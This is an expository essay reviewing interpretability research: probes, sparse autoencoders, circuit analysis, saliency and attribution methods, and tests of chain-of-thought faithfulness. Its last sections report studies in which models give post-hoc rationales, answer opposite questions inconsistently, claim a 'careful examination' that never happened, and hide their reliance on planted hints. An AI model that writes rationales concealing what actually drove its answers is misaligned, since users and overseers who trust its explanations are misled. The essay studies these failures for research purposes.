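Results for probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, depend heavily on the comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested whether probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although the gap grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may well contain part-of-speech information too, since the tokens alone reveal much of it, but the probes gave no good evidence of anything beyond what the tokens reveal.

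In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than that, so the trained layers had added some geographic information. If the embeddings had also been random, the comparison could have shown whether the model as a whole had learned any geography, but not where.

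### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. The researchers trained three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate the features are random, and the autoencoder learns only thresholds and directions.
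- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which means an angle of at most 37 degrees.

The paper reports that the handicapped versions scored about as well as the fully trained autoencoder: 0.87 against 0.90 on label scores, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. If these standard tests measured how well an autoencoder had found the model's features, the fully trained version should have scored much higher. The probing test measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a person's profession. In the editing test, researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and the model should then place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French. The editing score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving other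 facts unchanged.

The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different handicapped versions, and none of the three matches the trained autoencoder on everything. These are the results for one common type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
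| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, and they take the version's good scores as evidence that an autoencoder can do well without meaningful directions. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with the concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit still allows a lot of learning. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with the concept, and it lowered the editing score, but only to 0.68.

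The editing test also has a weakness. An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, because the test gives credit for leaving things unchanged. In a later layer of the same model, and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. Handicapped versions that score about 0.5 there have matched a result barely better than that of an edit with no effect.

The trained autoencoders seem only slightly better. Across all settings, they did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much scores change when someone reruns a test on the same autoencoder. Two single scores must differ by about 0.016 on labels, or 0.035 on single-feature probing, before the difference is reliable. By this standard, the 0.03 gap in label scores is reliable, but a 0.03 gap in probing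 could be noise. The label test was also easy, because the texts that didn't activate a feature were a random sample. Using near misses instead might have shown a larger gap.

Chanin found that on two benchmarks, at some settings, scores fell as the autoencoders trained, which would make an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one. Chanin also compared four variants of one design, each trained from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt its input. The most reliable measure of feature quality was a probing test that used 113 datasets instead of the usual five, so using more datasets should fix at least part of the problem.

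### Recovering features that are known to exist

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. They still explained about 71% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild its data fairly well from directions that mostly don't match the ones that generated it.

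The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. Its advantage didn't carry over to real language models, where handicapped TopK autoencoders came about as close to their trained counterpart as handicapped autoencoders of the other types did to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the artificial setting suited TopK.

Neither team concludes that sparse autoencoders find nothing. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of the evaluation methods, and Heap and colleagues explicitly leave room for autoencoders to capture more from trained models than from random ones. They cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork isn't visible in any single token, so a random network is unlikely to represent it without training.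 This suggests that abstract features make the best test cases, because simple structure in the input explains them less easily.

### Supposed features for reasoning

Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing texts with and without step-by-step reasoning and picking the features whose activations differ most. But reasoning texts also contain more words like "wait" and "let's", so this method could pick features that respond only to those words.

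*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a mathematical argument that autoencoders may capture words that accompany reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. Suppose every reasoning text adds a strength of 1 in the direction for "wait". The reasoning varies, so each text also adds a different mixture of 100 other directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. The two parts are equally large overall. A penalty on total strength moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount, say 0.2. The "wait" feature keeps a strength of 0.8, but about 95% of the others fall to zero. The argument assumes idealised features and leaves out how autoencoders train in practice, so it only gives a reason to look for the problem.

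The researchers took the 100 most promising features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting small effects. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% showed large effects.

They then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. They used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that did not. None of the 248 passed this test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", which could also appear in text without reasoning, such as a recipe.

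This test is much harder than one using random passages, and may be too hard. The model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature, and a search that long might find them for good features too. Running the same test on a feature with an uncontroversial label, such as one for a programming language, would help check this. If every feature fails, the test can't distinguish good features from bad ones. The paper also allows that a model might represent reasoning across many features at once, in which case no single feature could pass.

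### 45,543 readings of one small network

A method can do better on trained networks than on random ones and still give conflicting accounts of the same trained network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. It has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and it computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, for instance:

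- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

One way to find out what the network does is to look first for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the rest is removed. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. For each circuit, they then found every way of assigning a logical step to each neuron that was consistent with the circuit's activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

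The opposite strategy starts with a formula and looks for neurons that could carry out its steps. Researchers test a match with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input but give some neurons the activations they have on another. Suppose researchers think a neuron computes "a OR b". They run the network with both inputs at 0, but set this neuron to the activation it has when both inputs are 1. Under the first formula, "a OR b" is now 1 while "a AND b" is still 0, so the output should change to 1. If the neuron computed "a AND NOT b" instead, its value would be 0 for both pairs of inputs, so the output should stay at 0.

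This is a good test of what a single neuron does. But a formula can be matched to many different neurons and groups of neurons. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas and found 159 matches that passed every such test perfectly, with at least one for each formula.

The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two accounts as incompatible even if they contain the same formula and differ only in which neurons carry it out. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that does nothing. Still, as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. None of their networks had only one reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but not to one.

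### Two pathways, either of which is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through an even smaller case. Two neurons, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The loan example has the same structure, since the bank would have refused the loan for either the missed payment or the debt alone. A circuit containing only A gives the right output for every input, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the simpler circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are equally simple.

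Interventions can distinguish these circuits. If someone sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B implies an output of 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons fits both results. So at least some rival accounts exist because researchers haven't tried enough interventions. The right intervention is easy to see in this example, but finding it is much of the work in a large network, where a second pathway may operate only in certain contexts.

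### When the translation does the work

In causal abstraction, the more general theory to which interchange interventions belong, a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on both have matching effects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the theory becomes vacuous if this map can be any function. With a sufficiently flexible map, they achieved over 80% accuracy on interchange interventions in networks with random weights.

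A flexible enough map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Similarly, someone could write a codebook that "decodes" a shopping list into a sonnet, but the sonnet would come from the codebook.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which avoids the problem but could miss a real mechanism if the network stores information nonlinearly. This is the dilemma in the title, since loosening the restriction lets researchers find mechanisms everywhere. However, Sutter and colleagues also found that as a network trains, it needs a simpler map for perfect accuracy. This suggests that researchers should report how complicated a map they needed and compare it with the map that a random network needs for the same algorithm, because an accuracy score means little without that comparison.

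### Different settings, different circuits

Researchers can't check every circuit in a large model, so they rely on search tools with many settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) considers a company that uses such a tool to meet the EU AI Act's requirement to document the general logic of a high-risk system. Mahale asks whether a second analyst with equally reasonable settings would file the same explanation.

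The study tested GPT-2 small on a standard task, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour arises in many components in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) was that it arises in a few components in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most about 4% of their connections.

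Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, and with size left out of the statement, the rate of disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits matched for size. The tool therefore does better than this null model, but by a modest margin.

Mahale checked whether these circuits were equally valid accounts of one mechanism, like the ones in the XOR network, and found that two circuits agreed about which prompts they got right hardly more often than chance would predict. Many of the circuits weren't valid accounts at all, since a third had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits of that size gave the right answer only about half the time. The study therefore shows mainly that published settings often lead to bad explanations, which is a different problem from having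 too many good ones. It covers just one model and one task.

### Whether several valid accounts are a defect

Physicists can describe a pendulum with Lagrange's equations or with Hamilton's. The two theories use different quantities but predict the same motion, and having both does no harm. Méloux and colleagues mention this case when they ask whether explanations of networks need to be unique. Someone with practical aims could say that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network, and either formula for the XOR network is enough to predict its output.

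An explanation has to meet a higher standard when it is used for control. Suppose an engineer wants to remove a harmful behaviour, and one account places it in neuron A while another places it in neuron B. The first account implies that switching off A will stop the behaviour, and the second implies that it will continue. By contrast, Lagrange's and Hamilton's equations always predict the same experimental result.

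Several accounts are harmless, then, if they agree about every intervention, but accounts that agree only about the interventions someone has tried are still rivals, and the next step is to find an intervention on which they differ. People who believe, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, that a network has one ideal explanation have the most reason to look for such an intervention, because no one can tell from a perfect score shared by 159 matches which of them is the ideal one.

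Until someone finds that intervention, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence. For the two copying neurons, researchers would report that either pathway is enough. An auditor can still rely on whatever the remaining explanations have in common. With Mahale's circuits she would have little to rely on, since the two most common statements point to opposite ends of the model.

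## Attributions that look the same for different outputs

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog beside two heat maps, which are attributions drawn over the picture. The map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of evidence for "transverse flute". Rudin argues that such maps show which parts of a picture a network uses but not how it uses them. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, and a reader who saw only the husky map could not tell that the flute map looked like it. The maps for every label could be identical, even for a network that is always wrong.

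One way to test for this problem is to ask people which answer a map belongs to. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a widely used kind of heat map, reports a test of this kind using photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, such as a dog and a cat. The researchers made a separate map for each object and asked 43 online workers which of the two each map depicted. The test covered 90 pairs of image and object and compared four methods of making maps.

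Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Workers were right 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, a method that traces a score back through the network and drops negative contributions, and 53.33% of the time with an older method, Deconvolution. Combining either method with Grad-CAM raised the figure to 61.23%. If workers make mistakes equally often on both objects, an answer of "dog" at that accuracy favours the dog map by only about 1.6 to 1, or less than 0.7 bits.

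Another test in the paper would have penalised the flute map. The researchers took the five labels a network scored highest for each picture, which can include objects that aren't there. To pass, a label's map had to have its strongest point on the object if the object was in the picture, or stay below a threshold everywhere if it wasn't. Grad-CAM passed 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for an earlier method, which highlighted arbitrary regions for absent objects.

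Heat maps work better when rival explanations involve different parts of the picture. In one example from *Grad-CAM*, a network that sorted photographs into doctors and nurses got only 82% right on new pictures. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

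### How the scores are computed

If S(x) is the network's score for one answer, the gradient attribution for input i is ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes with that input. Grad-CAM takes gradients at a late layer of an image network, which produces many coarse grids, each showing where some pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the chosen answer's score with respect to that grid's values, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero.

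A gradient can be close to zero for an input that decided the outcome. Suppose one missed payment raises a loan model's refusal score almost to its maximum. A slightly worse payment record then makes little difference, although a clean one would have got the applicant her loan. Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients on a straight path to the actual input:

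IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Shapley-value methods also start from a baseline, but they add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much adding each input changes the output. The best-known version, SHAP, uses the training data as its baseline.

Consider again the applicant with a missed payment and a very large debt, and compare her with a baseline applicant who has neither. If either problem is enough for a refusal, whichever one arrives first gets all the credit. If a refusal needs both, the second one gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each problem scores 0.5 in both cases. Writing p for the missed payment and d for the debt, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, gives these results:

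| Rule | Refusal score | Shapley values | Integrated gradients | Gradients | If she pays off the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | p + d − pd | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | Refused |
| A refusal needs both | pd | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | Approved |

Shapley values and integrated gradients don't show her whether paying off the debt would help. The gradients do separate these two rules, but they would also be zero for a model that refuses everyone. Shapley values would distinguish that model, since both of its scores would be 0, but they don't separate the two rules.

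### Randomising the weights

Early critics of heat maps questioned whether the maps depended on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and making new maps at each stage. If a map hardly changed, it couldn't be explaining what the network had learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks had to memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks.

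Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The maps from the two failing methods resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using a network. Guided Grad-CAM had the best result in the test with online workers. It multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, and the Guided Backpropagation map presumably kept the combined map from changing.

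With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the scores' ranking by absolute value stayed similar. But their signs changed, so the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Someone who only looked at the maps could easily have missed the sign changes.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticised the test because its result depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for a random network may highlight it too. They therefore made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, of which only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for a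 random network. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a map of pure noise does very well on the test. The test rewards low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and two independent noise maps have almost nothing in common. But a faithful map may rightly stay partly the same. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a picture, the grass remains irrelevant however random the upper layers are. Many networks also have connections that skip over the randomised layer, so their outputs change less than one might expect.

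Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the network's score fell. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient methods that had beaten it on the randomisation test. Blurring is an imperfect test too, because the network may never have seen partly blurred pictures. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can show whether a map depends on the weights, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass the test.

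Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). One version averages each map over several slightly altered copies of the input, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes. According to *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), complexity means the entropy of the scores, so this version does not need a measure of similarity between pictures.

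But all these tests compare one network with another, so a method could pass them while giving the same map for the husky and the flute. Requiring different maps for different answers wouldn't be enough either, because maps of random noise would also differ. A reader must be able to learn something about the answers from the difference between the maps, such as which object the network would stop recognising if someone covered part of the picture.

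### One output's score minus a rival's

Contrastive attribution includes an alternative output in the calculation. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) begins with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution tends to give the highest score to "from", the last word of the prompt. That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

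Yin and Neubig therefore take the gradient of one word's score minus a rival's. If q(y | x) is the model's score for the word y after the prompt x, then the contrastive gradient for the i-th token is

g*(xᵢ) = ∇ₓᵢ [ q(barking | x) − q(crying | x) ]

Multiplying this gradient by the numbers that represent the token and adding up the products gives a single score. A positive score means the token favours "barking" over "crying". Because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, this score is the token's ordinary score for "barking" minus its ordinary score for "crying". Suppose "from" scores 3.0 for both words, while "dog" scores 1.0 for "barking" and 0.2 for "crying". The contrastive score is then 0 for "from" and 0.8 for "dog". If "barking" is compared with "walking" instead, "stop" becomes important, since people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from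 walking.

The same subtraction would give an almost blank map for Rudin's photograph. This would be useful, because it would show that the method attributes both answers to nearly the same evidence. But software often rescales a map so that its largest value is bright, which could turn tiny differences into a vivid picture.

To test the method on grammar, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The word "teenagers" determines which ending is correct, so a good attribution should score it highly. They compared three methods with and without a contrast, using two models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. For each method, they averaged 1 divided by the rank of the deciding word, which gives 1 if that word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Adding a contrast improved this average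 slightly for every method on both models. The largest gain was from 0.64 to 0.71, while random scores averaged 0.59.

When GPT-2 favoured the grammatical word, contrastive attributions did better on all three measures. When it favoured the wrong word, neither kind of attribution was clearly better. The second result is hard to interpret because a model that chose "herself" may not have used "teenagers". The measure assumes that the model relies on the grammatically relevant word, so a high score shows agreement with grammar and is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

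Yin and Neubig also tested whether the attributions helped people predict GPT-2. Ten graduate students in machine learning read prompts with two possible next words and chose the one they thought the model favoured. The model was right in half the cases, so always choosing the correct word would not have helped. These are the percentages of correct predictions, along with how often the students called an attribution useful:

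| Attribution shown | All cases | Model right | Model wrong | Called useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Adding a contrast improved the accuracy of students' predictions by about 1.5 percentage points for both methods, a gain Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. For erasure, the method that deletes tokens, it also raised the share of attributions that students called useful by 18 points, far more than it raised their accuracy. When the model was wrong, students did little better than guessing with any attribution, although developers most need explanations in those cases.

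### Contrastive maps of recent models' mistakes

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the method to newer models, mostly from the Qwen3 series. They collected 926 failures on four benchmarks covering instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would put the model back on track. They then subtracted the model's score for the replacement from its score for the wrong token, and passed this difference back through the network to divide it among the input tokens.

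A suitable pair of tokens existed in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, for a total of about 196 cases. Many failures have no single token at which the answer goes wrong, and in others no replacement token led the model to a correct answer. The method can't be used on such failures without relaxing these conditions.

Where there was a pair, the attribution over the input was usually informative on three of the four benchmarks. For example, when a user asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, the smallest model wrote a comma. The word "commas" clearly counted against writing one in a larger model's attribution, but not in the smallest model's. Giving too little weight to a relevant word was the most common diagnosis on all four benchmarks.

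Many failures in mathematics remained unexplained. In one case, the smallest model had calculated that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4, but it ranked 0 above 1 as the next digit, although the true value is about 1.415. Tan and colleagues think explaining such errors requires tracing the calculation through individual neurons. Scores for the input tokens are unlikely to be enough, since the right and wrong answers depend on the same numbers.

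Tan and colleagues judged by hand whether an attribution revealed the cause, so their results partly measure plausibility. They also report some causal evidence. Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to turn the model away from its mistake, but this doesn't test the diagnosis that the model gave "commas" too little weight. One could test that by deleting the ban on commas. If the model had ignored the ban, its preference for a comma should stay the same.

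They also found that tokens in the instructions counted more strongly against the mistake in larger models, and took this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But some of this follows from the arithmetic. The scores roughly add up to the difference they explain, so when a larger model prefers the right token, the total has to shift toward that token. The more informative result is that part of the shift comes from the instructions.

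### Equal attributions and opposite slopes

Suppose two models each take a single number x, and someone wants to know whether raising x slightly above 1 would raise the output. One model computes f(x) = x and the other computes g(x) = x − sin(2πx). Both give 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1. With 0 as the baseline, integrated gradients adds up the slope from x = 0 to x = 1, so the attribution is 1 for both models. The Shapley value is also 1 for both, since the only input receives the whole change in output. But raising x from 1 to 1.01 raises f to 1.01 and lowers g to about 0.95, because the slope at x = 1 is 1 for f and 1 − 2π, or about −5.3, for g.

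Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can happen with any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

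The proof starts with any behaviour of the model near x and any number φ. It then constructs a model that behaves that way near x but bends further from x, so that its output at x exceeds its average output over the baseline by φ. Completeness and linearity force the attribution to be φ, whatever the model does near x. The construction needs a baseline that lies partly outside the neighbourhood of x and a class of models flexible enough to include the constructed model, such as neural networks of reasonable size.

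Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether a model's output is rising or falling at x. Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability of recognising a falling model, and specificity the worst-case probability of recognising a rising one. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for any decision rule based only on the attribution. If a rule recognises every falling model at least 90% of the time, there must be rising models that it gets right at most 10% of the time. Someone could do as well by ignoring the model and saying "falling" 90% of the time. The attribution of 1 for f and g has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them.

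The same applies to whether an input matters at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. But the function sin(2πx) has an attribution of 0 at x = 1 even though its slope there is about 6.3. The theorem also applies to contrasts, because the husky score minus the flute score is another function of the input.

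The theorem concerns the worst case, and few real networks may wiggle like g, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. They found the true answers by varying each input within 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, and other methods that use only the neighbourhood of x, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, but each question was about a single pixel, which few users would ask about.

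### Questions the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to models too simple to bend in the required way. If a model just multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, most attribution methods recover its behaviour correctly. But slightly more complicated models can cause problems, such as the curves ax² − x that Bilodeau and colleagues consider, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the attribution at x = 1 is 0.36a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs about 31% of the time. The paper gives a range of 25% to 50% for such curves, but that range requires a further condition on the baseline. If the baseline has mean 0.7 and mean square 0.6, the signs differ only about 8% of the time.

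The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. It correctly predicts the effect of small enough changes, and would distinguish f from g. For larger changes it can mislead. At x = 1 the slope of g is steeply negative, yet raising x to 1.5 raises g to 1.5, just as it does f.

Attributions can also change when a bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. (A complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, which is different from having scores that add up.) Suppose income and savings carry nearly the same information. Two training runs may then produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on savings. Faithful rankings must put income first for one model and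 savings first for the other, so they aren't stable. This isn't an objection to a ranking that explains only the model that refused the applicant, but the reasons for her refusal could change after retraining even if her finances don't.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then testing the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and someone wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% of its range can change the output by at least one percentage point. By their formula, five random trials are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed rises steeply when several inputs may change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark.

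The applicant with the missed payment and the debt needs only three runs of the model: one without the missed payment, one without the debt and one without either. Calculating the Shapley values for the two problems requires the same three runs, but she can't tell from the resulting averages, 0.5 and 0.5, whether paying off the debt would get her the loan.

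## Chain-of-thought rationales and tests of their faithfulness

A rationale could give the loan applicant information that her Shapley values left out. If the bank used a language model, the model could write, "Either the missed payment or the debt would have been enough for a refusal." But this sentence helps her only if the model would have written something else had a refusal required both problems. For any rationale, we need to ask whether it would have been different if the model had reached its answer another way.

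Let r be the rationale and y the answer. According to H, the stated reasons led to the answer, and according to H′, something else did. The strength of the rationale as evidence for H is

LR = P(r | y, H) / P(r | y, H′)

Both probabilities take the answer as given because the reader already knows it. A rationale for refusing a loan differs from one for approving it, but a reader learns only the model's decision from that difference. Suppose the model writes "her debts are high for her income" in 80% of refusals caused by debt. It also writes this in 75% of refusals caused by the applicant's postcode, because people find debt a convincing reason. The ratio is 0.80 / 0.75, or about 1.07, which is less than a tenth of a bit of evidence. If a model can justify any answer equally well, whatever led to it, its rationales all have a ratio near 1.

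A model that could argue convincingly for either answer may still give its actual reasons for the one it chooses, but the persuasiveness of its rationale isn't evidence that it does, so some other test is needed. Having the model write its reasoning before its answer doesn't show that the rationale is faithful either, since the model may favour an answer before it starts writing and then produce reasoning that leads there. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

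### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for post-hoc reasoning by asking models pairs of opposite questions. One question was whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere, and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any practical sense, and again answered no. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Someone who read only one of the rationales might accept it, but the two together show that no single understanding of "south" produced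 both answers.

The researchers built 4,834 such pairs, about places, books, films and other subjects, and collected ten responses to each question from each of 15 models. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least five points on questions of that type, and the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often went against that lean. GPT-4o-mini gave unfaithful answers to 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku to 7.42%. The rates were much lower for models that reason at length before answering, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these models are at least a year old.

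A rival explanation is that word order affects which facts a model recalls. If it recalls a later release date for a film when the question names that film first, it might reason faithfully from a wrong date to a wrong answer. In the typical model, the facts changed but the argument didn't in 52% of the unfaithful pairs, so differences in recall could explain about half of them. They can't explain another 18%, in which the argument changed but the facts didn't. The researchers also found that activations recorded before the reasoning began already partly encoded the model's lean toward one answer.

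Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the questions are still ambiguous after several rounds of filtering. For models with unfaithfulness rates below that, ambiguity could in principle account for every case.

More reasoning didn't always reduce unfaithfulness. Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly increased its rate. With the lower limit, for 27% of the questions, the model said at least once in ten attempts that it lacked the information to answer. With the higher limit this fell to 6.5%, and in some cases the model invented reasons for a yes or a no instead.

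The same study looked at rationales that don't support their own answers. One competition problem is to find every n for which positive integers a, b and c satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example with n = 2, which failed, then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded, correctly, that only n = 1 works. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. The model may have guessed or remembered the answer and hidden the gap in its reasoning. But it may have generalised from the one failed example, in which case only the claim of a careful examination was false. Its later judgment shows that it could recognise the error, but not that it had recognised it when it wrote the solution.

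### Planted hints

Reversed questions can reveal that something other than the stated reasons affected an answer, but researchers then have to work out what it was. Planting a hint in the prompt avoids this problem because researchers supply the cause themselves. Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 and found that models often gave the answer the prompt nudged them towards without mentioning the nudge. Newer models did little better, with Chen and colleagues finding in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, as reported by Jia and Mu (2026) in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*.

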